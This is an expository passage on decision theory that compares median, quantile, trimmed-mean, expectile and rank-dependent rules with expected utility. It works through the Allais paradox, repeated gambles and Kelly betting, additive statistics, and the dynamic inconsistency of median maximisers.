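A stricter version of betweenness requires a mixture of a better and a worse lottery to rank strictly between them. The median fails it because every mixture of 10 and 0 ties with one of them.

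We can picture how betweenness differs from independence by drawing the lotteries over 0, 5 and 10 as points in a triangle, with a sure outcome at each corner. *Monotone additive statistics* (2021) explains that betweenness makes the lines of equally good lotteries straight, while independence also makes them parallel. The median divides the triangle into three regions. Lotteries with at least a 50% chance of 0 are worth 0, those with more than a 50% chance of 10 are worth 10, and the rest are worth 5. The borders between the regions are straight but not parallel, since they meet at the coin toss between 0 and 10.

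Independence implies betweenness. If two lotteries are equally good, independence lets us mix each of them with the second, which shows that a mixture of the two is as good as the second alone. A rule that fails betweenness therefore fails independence too, and one counterexample is enough for both. There is one for each of the three rules with a "no" in the betweenness column:

- Mean of quartiles: a lottery that pays −6 with probability 0.3 and 3 otherwise has quartiles of −6, 3 and 3, so it is worth 0, the same as a sure 0. An even mixture of the two pays −6 with probability 0.15, 0 with probability 0.5 and 3 with probability 0.35. Its quartiles are 0, 0 and 3, so it is worth 1.
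- Trimmed mean: a lottery that pays −7 with probability 0.2 and 1 otherwise is worth 0 after trimming. Mixing it evenly with a sure 0 halves the chance of −7 to 0.1, which trimming removes completely, so the mixture is worth 0.375.
- Rank-dependent utility: with r(p) = p² and outcomes measured in utility, a coin toss between 0 and 4 is worth 0.25 × 4 = 1. An even mixture of this toss and a sure 1 is worth 0.75² × 1 + 0.25² × 3 = 0.75.

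These violations lead to odd choices. Someone who ranks options by the mean of quartiles or the trimmed mean would pay to have a coin choose between two options she finds equally good. Someone who uses r(p) = p² would pay to avoid having the coin choose.

Expectiles satisfy betweenness because a value that balances elation against disappointment in each of two lotteries also does so in any mixture of them. But they violate independence. With β = 1, a coin toss between 0 and 90 is exactly as good as a sure 30. If we mix each evenly with a sure 0, the toss becomes a 25% chance of 90, worth about 12.9, and the sure 30 becomes a 50% chance of 30, worth 10.

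Betweenness also matters for scoring forecasts. Suppose a bank asks forecasters for one figure that summarises tomorrow's losses, and wants a score that rewards honest answers. The expected score under a mixture of two distributions is a weighted average of the expected scores under each, so an answer that is best for both distributions is also best for the mixture. A suitable score can therefore exist only if mixing two distributions with the same figure leaves that figure unchanged.

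Among rules that weight outcomes by rank, only the mean and the quantiles meet this condition, along with variants of the quantiles that handle cases such as a coin toss between 0 and 10 differently. Kou and Peng reached this result in *On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk* (2014), and Wang and Ziegel confirmed it with a short proof in *Distortion Risk Measures and Elicitability* (2014). Armstrong's compromise between the median and the mean therefore fails the condition, whatever the cut points or trimming share. Averaging several quantiles violates betweenness unless the average weights all quantiles evenly, which gives the mean.

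Rules based on ranks satisfy a different substitute for independence, called comonotonic independence, which Menahem Yaari and David Schmeidler used in the 1980s. It mixes amounts instead of probabilities, and applies only to comonotonic assets, whose payoffs never move in opposite directions. Three stalls that all earn more the sunnier it gets are an example. If someone likes the first stall at least as much as the second, she must like owning half of the first and half of the third at least as much as owning half of the second and half of the third.

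Independence can therefore be weakened to either betweenness or comonotonic independence, and Chew and Epstein (1989) observe that expected utility is the only theory common to both approaches. Quantiles satisfy both conditions, but they are not a counterexample because Yaari and Schmeidler also assumed a form of continuity that, as Wang and Ziegel note, excludes single quantiles.

### Strict dominance and Manski's repair

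A commenter on Armstrong's post about the median described a policy with three possible outcomes: one pony, two ponies, or the conversion of the universe into paperclips. The median outcome is one pony, so the median rule rates the policy as highly as a guaranteed pony.

Suppose the three outcomes are equally likely, and a second policy is the same except that getting no pony replaces the end of the universe. The second policy dominates the first, but both have a median of one pony, so a median maximiser is indifferent between them. The mean of quartiles is higher for the second policy because the bad outcome has a probability of a third. The mean of quartiles would be the same for both policies if that probability were 0.2, as would the 10% trimmed mean if it were 0.05.

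Manski worked out when a quantile maximiser prefers a dominating lottery to the one it dominates. Let q be the τ-quantile of the dominated lottery. The maximiser strictly prefers the better lottery if its chance of giving q or less is below τ, and is otherwise indifferent. The better pony policy has a two-thirds chance of giving one pony or fewer, which is more than a half, so a median maximiser is indifferent.

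Manski thought that the rule left people indifferent in too many cases, and suggested breaking ties by comparing further quantiles. In his sequential version, a person compares two lotteries at each quantile level on a list, in order, until she finds a difference. If her list starts with 0.5 and then 0.25, she rejects the policy that might end the universe, because its 0.25-quantile is lower.

A short list of quantile levels still misses some differences. If the chance of the universe ending were 0.2, she would need a level of 0.2 or lower to detect it. A list that includes every fraction between 0 and 1 will eventually distinguish any two lotteries. As Manski and Mullahy explain, this guarantees that she prefers a lottery that strictly dominates another. No quantile of the dominating lottery is lower than the other's, so the first difference she finds must favour it. The method still needs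 only a ranking of outcomes.

The repair makes the problem with continuity worse. With a complete list, the person is never indifferent between two different lotteries. Continuity requires some mixture of the best and worst of three lotteries to be as good as the middle one, so it now fails whenever the middle lottery isn't itself such a mixture. If outcomes are amounts of money, she also can't represent her ranking by giving each lottery a single number.

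Tie-breaking doesn't have to cost more than continuity. Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel, in *An Overview of Lexicographic Choice Under Uncertainty*, describe versions of expected utility that compare options by one criterion after another and weaken only that axiom. But the sequential quantile rule also loses betweenness, as an example shows:

| Lottery | Median | 0.25-quantile |
|---|---|---|
| −100 with probability 0.3, 10 otherwise | 10 | −100 |
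| 5 for sure | 5 | 5 |
| Mixture of 80% of the first and 20% of the second | 10 | 5 |

The mixture has only a 24% chance of −100, so its 0.25-quantile is 5. It has the same median as the first lottery and a higher 0.25-quantile. Someone whose list starts with 0.5 and 0.25 therefore ranks the mixture above both lotteries in it.

The repair also doesn't make anyone more cautious when the medians differ. A person who uses this list still prefers a 60% chance of 10.01 and a 40% chance of ruin to a sure 10, because the gamble has the higher median and she never considers the second level.

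### The Allais paradox

In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais devised two choices that are now the standard evidence against independence. We can describe them using a draw from 100 numbered tickets.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure million | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| 99% gamble | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| 11% chance | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
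| 10% chance | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

The first choice is between the sure million and the 99% gamble, and the second is between the 11% chance and the 10% chance. Most people choose the sure million and the 10% chance.

No utility function makes both of these choices maximise expected utility. The sure million has a higher expected utility than the 99% gamble exactly when

0.11 × u($1 million) > 0.10 × u($5 million) + 0.01 × u($0).

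The 11% chance has a higher expected utility than the 10% chance under exactly the same condition, because the two options in each pair differ only on tickets 1 to 11, and in the same way. Independence therefore requires a person who takes the sure million to take the 11% chance as well.

The next table gives each option's value under the six rules, for someone whose utilities for $0, $1 million and $5 million are 0, 1 and 2.

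| Rule | Sure million | 99% gamble | 11% chance | 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 1 | 1.09 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Median | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean of quartiles | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Trimmed mean, 10% | 1 | 1 | 0.0125 | 0 |
| Expectile, β = 1 | 1 | 1.04 | 0.058 | 0.105 |
| Rank-dependent utility, r(p) = p² | 1 | 0.990 | 0.0121 | 0.0200 |

Only rank-dependent utility gives the usual pattern here. Under expected utility, losing one percentage point of probability matters equally whatever the starting probability. With r(p) = p², lowering the chance of at least a million from 100% to 99% reduces its weight by 0.0199, while lowering it from 11% to 10% reduces its weight by only 0.0021. A person who weights probabilities this way will give up much more to avoid the first loss than the second. To show the usual pattern, she also needs a utility function that flattens out as the amount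 of money grows. If $5 million were worth five times as much to her as $1 million, she would take the 99% gamble.

Expectiles can also produce the pattern, but with β = 1 the utility function must be even flatter. If $5 million has a utility of 1.15, the 99% gamble is worth about 0.995 and the 10% chance is worth slightly more than the 11% chance. This result is expected because the Allais paradox led Gul to weaken independence in his theory of disappointment aversion, as Bellini and colleagues recount.

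The median maximiser violates independence, but she is indifferent in both pairs, so her rule doesn't explain the best-known violation. Other quantiles don't explain it either. A quantile maximiser strictly prefers the sure million only if τ is 0.01 or less, and then she values both the 11% and the 10% chance at 0. The trimmed mean even favours the 11% chance, because trimming removes the other option's entire $5 million prize.

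Manski's sequential rule can produce the pattern. If the list of levels starts 0.5, 0.01, 0.95, the options in each choice tie on the median. The 0.01-quantile then settles the first choice in favour of the sure million, and the 0.95-quantile settles the second in favour of the 10% chance. But a list that starts 0.5, 0.95 selects the 99% gamble in the first choice, and the theory does not specify which list to use. Manski thought it quixotic to expect any model so simple to account for all behaviour under uncertainty.

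### Is independence a demand of rationality?

Manski distinguished three attitudes to results like these. Some theorists find the axioms so compelling that they consider any violation irrational and expect people to correct it once they notice it. Others regard expected utility as a central ideal that needs modification. A few, including Manski, are willing to call any consistent ranking of probability distributions rational if it respects weak dominance.

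The main argument for independence is that only one branch of a lottery ever happens. Someone who draws ticket 5 never gets what ticket 50 would have paid, so it is hard to see how that amount could affect the value of her prize the way milk can improve tea when she drinks them together. Paul Samuelson defended the axiom this way in the early 1950s. Leonard Savage at first made the usual choices in Allais's problem, which violate the axiom, but after arranging the prizes by ticket number he decided that he had made a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists further worries, including that people who violate the axiom may turn down free information or fail to keep to their plans.

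Critics reply that some features of a lottery belong to the whole and not to any one branch. Whether tickets 12 to 100 pay a million or nothing doesn't affect what ticket 1 pays, but it determines whether the person can have a guaranteed million, and she may care about guarantees. On Buchak's account, she can give extra weight to the worst cases without misjudging how good each prize is. Buchak can accept Samuelson's argument that the prizes don't affect each other's value, but rejects the further step of concluding that a lottery's value must be a sum over its branches.

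Defenders of expected utility can also argue that the usual choices don't violate independence. Someone who takes the 99% gamble and draws ticket 1 gets nothing and regrets passing up a sure million. If "$0 with regret" is a worse outcome than "$0", the two pairs no longer have the same outcomes on tickets 1 to 11, and an expected utility maximiser can make both choices.

This answer has problems. If we can always redescribe outcomes to fit a person's choices, the axiom no longer rules anything out. Expected utility theory also requires preferences over all lotteries, including impossible ones, such as a lottery that gives "$0 and regret at passing up a sure million" to someone who never had the chance of a sure million. And regret doesn't explain every case. We could give the money to a charity and never tell the chooser which ticket came up. If she still made the usual choices, regret at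 the result couldn't be the reason.

The Allais paradox is a reasonable argument for letting people violate independence, but it gives little support to the median. People who make the usual choices become more willing to gamble once certainty is no longer available. In 1979, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that most of their subjects preferred a sure 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000, but preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. The median maximiser at the start of this section did the opposite. She turned down a sure 5 for a 60% chance of 10 and became cautious only when we reduced the chance of winning anything, which a concern for guarantees can't explain.

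A better defence of the median starts from the idea that only the order of outcomes matters. Suppose someone accepts this and continuity. Then there is some probability p at which she is indifferent between a sure 5 and a gamble that gives 10 with probability p and otherwise 0. Replacing the 10 with 20 keeps the outcomes in the same order, so she must also be indifferent between a sure 5 and a gamble that gives 20 with probability p and otherwise 0. She must therefore be indifferent between the two gambles, which violates independence because she prefers 20 to 10.

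This argument does not seem to apply to Manski's rule of maximising the chance of a result above a fixed threshold. Kenneth Arrow noticed in 1951 that this chance is an expected utility, with a utility of 1 above the threshold and 0 elsewhere, so the rule satisfies all four axioms. But with a threshold of 5, a person who follows the rule is indifferent between a sure 10 and a sure 20.

Someone who can only rank outcomes, and who cares about every step in the ranking, therefore can't satisfy both continuity and independence, and it would be odd to call her irrational for failing to satisfy both. If she does know how much better one outcome is than another, she needs some other reason to ignore the difference.

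## Do many separate choices bring the median back to the mean?

Most of the odd verdicts so far come from looking at a single choice, where Armstrong conceded that a median maximiser does badly. He argued that this matters less than it seems because people make thousands of choices. If a person picks one policy to cover them all, the policy with the highest median result should be close to the one with the highest mean.

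His argument starts from the fact that the mean μ and the median m of a lottery X are never more than one standard deviation σ apart:

|μ − m| = |E(X − m)| ≤ E|X − m| ≤ E|X − μ| ≤ σ.

The second inequality holds because no point has a smaller average distance from the outcomes than the median. The total of n independent gambles, each with mean μ and standard deviation σ, has a mean of nμ and a standard deviation of σ√n. Taking a hundred times as many gambles therefore multiplies the mean by 100, but multiplies the largest possible gap between mean and median by only 10.

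For example, suppose a bet costs 0.3 and pays 1 with probability 0.4.

| Number of bets | Mean gain | Median gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | −0.3 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 |

A median maximiser refuses a single bet but accepts a package of a hundred. If she can take any number up to a hundred, she takes 99, because the median number of wins is 40 with either 99 or 100 bets and she saves one stake. Her mean gain is then 0.1 lower than if she took all hundred. Armstrong pointed out that, however many bets of this kind are on offer, her mean gain falls short of a mean maximiser's by less than 1.

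Repetition also makes her refuse some bets that she would accept singly. The lottery Usual pays 15 with probability 0.8 and loses 100 otherwise. The median total is 45 for three independent plays but −55 for four, so she would accept three plays and refuse four.

### Seat belts and house insurance

Armstrong tested the argument on a case where choosing by the median looks terrible. Suppose each car journey without a seat belt carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of a death that the belt would prevent, and a person will make 20,000 journeys. Buckling up is a tiny nuisance, and no amount of it is as bad as dying. If she never wears a belt, her chance of dying this way is about 18%, so her median outcome is to survive without the nuisance. If she chooses by the median, she therefore never buckles up.

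Armstrong called this result ridiculous, but blamed it on treating seat belts in isolation. People also decide whether to look before crossing the road, whether to smoke and how close to walk to the edge of a tall building. Suppose our median maximiser faces 200,000 choices like these, each with the same risk. If she took no precautions, she would have an 86% chance of dying, so death would be her median outcome. She therefore takes precautions about 130,700 times and goes without them the other 69,300 times, which keeps her chance of death just under 50%. With two million such choices, she would take precautions in 96.5% of them.

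As the number of choices grows, her behaviour gets closer to that of an expected utility maximiser, who takes every precaution. But her chance of dying stays just under 50%, because she always skips as many precautions as she can without making death the median outcome.

Armstrong acknowledged this and tried to improve the result by adding injuries. If she also wants to avoid light injuries, she has to keep the chance of any harm below 50%. Light injuries are much more common than deaths, so this should make her chance of dying very low. If light injuries were 100 times as common as deaths in every choice she faces, her chance of dying would be below 1%.

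Alex Mennen, commenting on Armstrong's post, replied that a median maximiser still wouldn't choose a light injury over death. If two policies differ only in that one carries a 49% chance of death and the other a 49% chance of a light injury, she has no reason to prefer the second. Once an injury has put her in the worse half of her possible outcomes, she also has no reason to prevent further harm. Mennen added that Armstrong's argument works only if precautions against light injury are less of a nuisance than precautions that reduce the risk of death by the same amount.

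Mennen's more ordinary example was house insurance. The premium makes the homeowner slightly worse off in every future where the house survives. The payout helps only in futures where it doesn't, and these are in the worse half with or without the money. Mennen concluded that insurance is worth nothing to a median maximiser, who would therefore get a real decision wrong. Armstrong answered that we should consider the policy together with all the homeowner's other financial decisions or, if necessary, with every decision in her life.

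Each of them is partly right, because other uncertainty makes a median maximiser sensitive to moderate risks but not to differences between disasters. Suppose that, without a fire, her final wealth is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1 million, and that there is an independent 1% chance of a fire that costs her 200,000. The fire risk lowers her median wealth by its expected loss of 2,000, so she would pay up to 2,000 for full cover. But if the fire would cost her 700,000, cover for 100,000 of that is worth nothing to her, although its expected payout is 1,000. Losing 600,000 would leave her below her median wealth just as surely as losing 700,000.

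Mennen accepted that uncertainty about the rest of life helps, but noticed that it leaves a jump where the risk of death reaches 50%. If a person's risk of death d is below 50%, her median outcome is the (0.5 − d)/(1 − d) quantile of the futures in which she lives. With no risk, this is the median of those futures. At a risk of 20% it is the 37.5th percentile, and at 49% it is about the 2nd. Her reason to reduce the risk therefore grows as it approaches 50%. Above 50%, her median outcome is death, so she doesn't care whether the risk is 51% or 99%.

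Houshalter was not convinced that refusing to wear a seat belt is a mistake for someone who will ride in a car once and never face another danger. Mennen offered a clearer case, a button that kills you with probability 0.49 and otherwise gives you $5. A median maximiser with no other decisions to make would press it. Mennen thought a procedure that fails such an easy problem is unlikely to do well on harder ones, even if averaging over many choices hides its faults.

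Armstrong's last suggestion was to count choices that a person can imagine facing as well as those she expects to face. This would bring the median closer to the mean but also weaken the case for using the median. Mennen observed that if the two rules are similar enough, a median maximiser might pay Pascal's mugger.

### Gambles that multiply

Mennen also objected that the argument treats a person's utility as a sum of separate effects, while real choices interact. Armstrong replied that the argument didn't require separate effects, though he didn't know whether interactions would help or hurt it. They can hurt it a great deal for investments, where each return multiplies the amount left by the last one.

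In an example that the physicist Ole Peters often uses, a fair coin multiplies a person's wealth by 1.5 on heads and by 0.6 on tails. Mean wealth grows by 5% a round, since (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a head and a tail together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so median wealth falls by about 5% a round. For someone who starts with 1,000 and plays 100 rounds, mean final wealth is about 131,500 and median final wealth is about 5. Her chance of finishing with more than 1,000 is 14%.

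The mean and the median are still within one standard deviation of each other, but after 100 rounds the standard deviation is more than 4,500 times the mean, so this barely limits how far apart they can be. Armstrong's argument works only if the standard deviation shrinks relative to the mean, and here it grows.

We can recover the argument by taking logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. The logarithm of her wealth is a sum of independent terms, so over many rounds its median gets relatively close to its mean. Taking logarithms doesn't change the order of outcomes, so the policy with the highest median wealth also has the highest median log wealth. Over many rounds, maximising median wealth therefore leads back to maximising the mean of log wealth rather than the mean of wealth.

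Maximising expected log wealth is the Kelly rule, which John Kelly published in 1956 as a way of deciding how much to bet. Suppose the player can stake only part of her wealth on each toss, winning 50% of the stake on heads and losing 40% of it on tails. Starting with 1,000, she has these results after 100 rounds:

| Share staked each round | Mean wealth | Median wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
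| 25% (Kelly) | 3,463 | 1,861 |
| 50% | 11,814 | 1,000 |
| 100% | 131,501 | 5 |

Ethier (2004), in *The Kelly system maximizes median fortune*, proved that the link between Kelly betting and the median holds more generally than in his earlier result, which relied on asymptotic assumptions. But with only a few rounds, the best stake for the median can be very different from Kelly's. Long (2026), in *Exact Finite-Horizon Quantile Kelly for Repeated Multi-Outcome Events*, calculates that stake exactly for someone who bets the same share of her wealth every round. It is the stake given by the Kelly rule with the probability of winning replaced by the relevant quantile of the number of wins, divided by the number of rounds.

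For an even-money bet that wins with probability 0.6, the Kelly stake is 20% of wealth. A median maximiser with one round stakes everything, because her median result is a win. With two rounds, her median result is one win and one loss, so she stakes nothing. With three rounds, her median result is two wins and one loss, so she stakes a third of her wealth each round, which is the Kelly stake for a win probability of two-thirds.

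Long also proves that as the number of rounds grows, the best bet for any fixed quantile approaches the Kelly bet. In the same example, a cautious person who maximises the 0.05-quantile stakes 4% if there are 100 rounds and about 18% if there are 10,000. The level τ, which alone represents a quantile maximiser's attitude to risk in a single choice, makes almost no difference to the bet when there are enough rounds. Some investors reduce their risk by always investing a fixed fraction of the Kelly bet. *Portfolio Selection under Median and Quantile Maximization* finds that in its 2020 model, this strategy is consistent with maximising the median only if the fraction is one.

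The statistician Leo Breiman showed in 1961 that in favourable games the Kelly rule is optimal in the long run, both for reaching a large target quickly and for the size of the player's fortune after a given number of plays. *Risk-Constrained Kelly Gambling* (2016) states a strong form of the second result, that with probability one the ratio of the Kelly bettor's wealth to that of someone who bets differently grows without limit.

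This didn't persuade the economist Paul Samuelson, who objected that someone can be almost certain to end up ahead and still have a lower expected utility. In the coin game, a player who stakes 25% finishes ahead of one who stakes everything about 96% of the time. In the other 4% of cases, the bolder player may win by so much that her mean wealth is still 38 times as high. If she cares only about mean wealth, the Kelly rule gives her no reason to change. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, lists maximising the median as one of the rule's good properties, but also says the rule maximises expected utility for someone with logarithmic utility. The rule's success therefore supports expected utility theory at least as much as it supports choosing by medians. Maximising expected logarithmic utility also gives more sensible advice over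 a few rounds, since it recommends staking 20% whether there is one round to play or a thousand.

### Common risks and heavy tails

Even when gains add up, the argument assumes the gambles are independent. Suppose someone can take a hundred of the bets that cost 0.3 and pay 1, but all of them depend on the economy. In a good year, which has probability 0.4, each bet wins with probability 0.7. In a bad year, each wins with probability 0.2. Each bet's overall chance of winning is still 0.4, so the mean gain from a hundred bets is 10. But the median number of wins is 24, which gives a median loss of 6. With 10,000 bets, the mean gain is 1,000 and the median loss is about 960. Taking more bets averages out the luck within a year but doesn't reduce the risk that the year is bad.

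Armstrong thought that a median maximiser would make a trivial sacrifice to avert a risk to all of humanity, because she would see it as just one more thing that could kill her. He left open whether a large group of median maximisers would collectively make a large sacrifice.

The commenter Lumifer pointed out that bounding the gap between the median and the mean by one standard deviation is useless if heavy tails make the variance infinite. Armstrong correctly replied that the average distance from the mean, E|X − μ|, also bounds this gap and is finite whenever the mean is. For independent copies of such a lottery, the median total per gamble still approaches the mean, but the approach can be very slow. If the chance of an outcome above x falls in proportion to x to the power −1.2, there is a mean but no finite variance. Making the spread of the total ten times smaller relative to its mean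 then takes a million times as many gambles, compared with a hundred times as many when the variance is finite.

Rare outcomes can cause the same delay even when the variance is finite. If a prize has probability p, a person needs about 0.69/p independent tries to be more likely than not to win it at least once. For a one-in-a-million prize, that is about 693,000 tries, which is more than most people will get, so long-run convergence doesn't help them.

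### Why the value of a bet depends on everything else

When we add two independent lotteries, the mean of the total is the sum of their means, but the median of the total can differ from the sum of their medians. Suppose a ticket pays 1 with probability 0.4 and nothing otherwise. Its median is 0. Two independent tickets have only a 36% chance of paying nothing, so the median of their total is 1.

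A median maximiser with no tickets would pay nothing for the first, but if she already has one, a second raises her median by 1. The third adds nothing, the fourth adds 1, and the fifth and sixth add nothing. Although the tickets are identical and independent, how much another one is worth to her depends on how many she already has.

Uncertainty unrelated to her decision, which economists call background risk, also matters. If the rest of her income is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 100, one ticket raises her median by exactly 0.4, the ticket's mean. She would then buy it for 0.3, although she would refuse it if her income were certain. We would therefore need to know about her job, health and investments to advise her on a small bet.

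If she ignores all this and decides each matter separately, her choices can be plainly bad when we put them together. Suppose she faces two independent choices:

- She can have a 51% chance of 2, or she can have 1 for sure plus a 49% chance of 2 more. The medians are 2 and 1, so she takes the first.
- She can have a 51% chance of 1 or a 49% chance of 1. The medians are 1 and 0, so she again takes the first.

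| Total | Chance with the options she takes | Chance with the options she rejects |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 76% | 100% |
| At least 2 | 51% | 74% |
| At least 3 | 26% | 49% |
| 4 | 0% | 24% |

The pair she rejects stochastically dominates the pair she takes, although neither choice violates dominance on its own. Considering both decisions together wouldn't help much here, because all four combinations have a median of 2, so she would be indifferent among them.

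### Which rules add up?

When Armstrong proposed the mean of quantiles, he also hoped it could extend the mean to distributions that don't have one. The commenter gjm suggested that a good extension might satisfy pseudomean(X) + pseudomean(Y) = pseudomean(X + Y), but suspected that Armstrong's didn't. Armstrong replied that he was looking for exactly that property.

Xiaosheng Mu, Luciano Pomatto, Philipp Strack and Omer Tamuz have since worked out which rules have this property for independent lotteries. The 2024 version of *Monotone additive statistics* considers every way of giving a number to lotteries with bounded outcomes that meets these conditions:

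- The number depends only on the distribution, and a sure amount is worth itself.
- A lottery is never worth less than one it dominates.
- The sum of two independent lotteries is worth the sum of their separate values.

Besides the mean, one example is

K_a(X) = (1/a) log E[e^(aX)],

for any number a other than zero. This is additive because, for independent lotteries, the expectation of e^(aX) × e^(aY) is the product of the two expectations, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum. K_a is also what a lottery is worth to an expected utility maximiser with an exponential utility function, whose choices don't depend on how rich she is. She is cautious if a is negative and seeks risk if a is positive. As a approaches zero, K_a approaches the mean. As a goes to minus or plus infinity, it approaches the worst or the best possible outcome.

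The theorem is that every rule that meets the conditions is a weighted average of these:

Φ(X) = ∫ K_a(X) dμ(a),

where μ is a set of weights that sum to one, spread over the values of a from minus infinity to plus infinity. The main step in the proof is to show that if K_a is higher for X than for Y at every a, then there is some independent lottery Z for which X + Z dominates Y + Z. A rule that respects dominance must value X + Z at least as highly as Y + Z. If it is also additive, we can subtract the value of Z from both sides, so it must value X at least as highly as Y.

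Here is what several rules give for one, two and three of the tickets that pay 1 with probability 0.4:

| Rule | One ticket | Two tickets | Three tickets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.40 | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| K_a with a = −1 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Median | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean of quartiles | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Trimmed mean, 10% from each end | 0.375 | 0.75 | 1.17 |
| Expectile, β = 1 | 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.99 |

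The mean of quartiles and the trimmed mean happen to double for two tickets, but they fail at three.

Armstrong's convergence argument shows why averages of quantiles can't be additive. If such a rule were additive, a thousand independent copies of a lottery would be worth a thousand times as much as one copy. These rules also scale with the stakes, so dividing the total by a thousand would divide its value by a thousand, and the average of the copies would be worth as much as a single copy. But the average of many copies is almost certain to be close to the mean, so all its quantiles strictly between 0 and 1 are close to the mean as well. A single copy would therefore have to be worth its mean. The same reasoning shows that trimmed means, and expectiles other than the mean, can't be additive.

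This argument doesn't apply to the worst and best outcomes, because averaging doesn't change them. Hurwicz's weighted average of the two is therefore additive, as is any weighted average of the worst outcome, the best outcome and the mean. Spectral rules in general are additive only for comonotonic assets, which never move in opposite directions.

A person who wants to ignore background risk also needs an additive rule. Suppose her preference between two lotteries never changes when we add the same independent lottery to both. She finds X as good as getting Φ(X) for certain, so X + Y is as good as Φ(X) + Y, which is as good as Φ(X) + Φ(Y). *Monotone additive statistics* also shows that, given mild conditions, two people who make independent choices for the same organisation can be sure of avoiding dominated combinations only if both use the same rule from this family.

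The theorem mostly rules out what Armstrong wanted, a rule that adds up like the mean but doesn't let extremes dominate. Each K_a rule can limit extremes on only one side. With a = −0.01, Long shot (2,000 with probability 0.01, otherwise nothing) is worth about 1, and no larger prize would raise that by even 0.01. But raising the loss in Usual from 100 to 1,000 would lower its value from −21 to −839, far below its new mean of −188. A positive a limits the effect of small chances of huge losses, but gives small chances of huge prizes even more weight than the mean does. No weighted average of these rules can limit extremes on both sides.

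There is even less choice if outcomes are unbounded. Fritz, Mu and Tamuz (2019), in *Monotone additive statistics on heavy-tailed convolution semigroups*, proved that for the set of all distributions with a finite mean, the only additive rules that respect dominance are multiples of the mean. For the set of all distributions, the only such rule gives every distribution the value zero. So no rule that respects dominance, including Armstrong's mean of quantiles, can provide an additive extension of the mean to every distribution.

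If we require additivity for all lotteries, including dependent ones, the mean is the only statistic left, even when outcomes are bounded. *On expected utility, part 2* gives a reason someone might want this, which applies even to a single choice. Suppose you can either save one person for certain or draw from an urn of 100 numbered balls and save 1,000 people if ball 1 comes up. The balls are equally likely, so it makes no difference to Bob, one of the thousand, whether ball 1 or ball 2 saves him. We can therefore move people one at a time to other balls until each ball saves ten. The gamble then saves ten people for certain, which is clearly better than saving one.

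A median maximiser has to reject one of these steps, since the median is zero at the start and ten at the end. She can say that the value of saving Bob depends on who else survives with him. That is reasonable for some groups, such as a string quartet, but harder to defend for a thousand strangers.

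## Can a person who follows these rules keep to a plan?

A person who picks one policy for a whole series of choices still has to carry it out one choice at a time. Someone who chooses by the median may want to abandon her policy halfway through, even when she planned for everything that has happened so far.

She plays a game that ends immediately with probability 0.4, leaving her with nothing. If the game continues, she chooses between a sure 5 and a gamble that pays 10 with probability 0.6 and nothing otherwise. The earlier example of how the median violates independence used the same numbers.

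| | Take the 5 | Take the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Prospects at the start | 60% chance of 5 | 36% chance of 10 |
| Median at the start | 5 | 0 |
| Median on reaching the choice | 5 | 10 |

Before the game she plans to take the 5, but if she reaches the choice she takes the gamble, though she has learned only that the game didn't end immediately. Economists call this dynamic inconsistency. It can't happen to an expected utility maximiser, because the 40% chance of nothing adds the same amount to the expected utility of both plans, so whichever option is better on arrival was also better at the start.

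In this game, the reversal affects anyone whose τ is above 0.4 and no higher than 0.64. *Dynamic Quantile Models of Rational Behavior* (de Castro and Galvao, 2018) gives an example for τ between 0.5 and 0.75, in which a person prefers one asset today even though she will prefer the other tomorrow, whatever she learns. Other rules that violate independence, such as expectiles, can cause the same kind of reversal.

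### A money pump

A trader can profit from the reversal. Suppose the median maximiser holds a ticket that automatically enters her in the gamble if the game gets that far.

1. Before the game, the trader offers to replace the gamble with a sure 5 for a fee of 1. This raises her median from 0 to 4, so she pays.
2. The game begins. With probability 0.4 it ends immediately, and she has lost 1.
3. If the game continues, the trader offers to give her the gamble back for another 1. Keeping the 5 would leave her with 4 after the first fee, while the gamble has a median of 8 after both fees, so she pays again.

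She now has the gamble she started with and has paid 2 for it. Whatever happens, she ends up either 1 or 2 worse off than if she had refused both trades. She would accept both trades even at a fee of 4 each, paying 6.4 on average for a ticket with a mean pay-off of 3.6.

The first trade works only if she doesn't foresee the second and considers the ticket by itself. If she held two such tickets for independent games and looked at the total, she would keep both gambles, because the median total is 10 with two gambles and 5 if she swaps either or both. The second trade works only if she ignores the part of the game that is over and applies the median again to what remains. The trader needs to know her τ but doesn't need to know more about the odds than she does.

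### Choosing one policy and sticking to it

Armstrong thought that picking a single policy by its median result, which he called an "ultra-choice", would avoid these problems. He argued that independence doesn't apply to someone who makes only one choice. Philosophers call sticking to such a plan resolute choice. In the game, a resolute median maximiser takes the 5 when she reaches the choice, and she turns down the trader's second offer.

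The main drawback is that her choice depends on things that could have happened but didn't. If the chance of the game ending immediately had been 0.1 instead of 0.4, the plan to gamble would have had a 54% chance of winning 10, and she would have gambled. Her choice switches when the chance of an early end is one in six. By the time she chooses, the game hasn't ended and her options are the same in both cases, so a resolute person needs some reason to care about a danger that has already passed.

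A resolute plan can also leave her with no reason to make obvious improvements. Suppose that if the game ends early, she can choose between 4 and nothing. The plan's median is 5 whichever she picks, so she is indifferent. If she instead applied the median rule at that point, she would take the 4. Manski's method of breaking ties with a lower quantile would also fix this case.

The policy has to cover every situation she might face, and she chooses it using the probabilities she assigns at the start. She can use what she learns later to see which of her instructions applies, but not to reconsider them. This is a lot to ask of a person, but designers often specify objectives for machines this way. *Long-Term Sequential Decision Making Under Risk* (Mirzanejad, Bourdache and Mouaddib, 2026) calls planning "resolute" when an agent commits to one policy at the outset and judges it by the distribution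 of its total return.

### Planning around later choices

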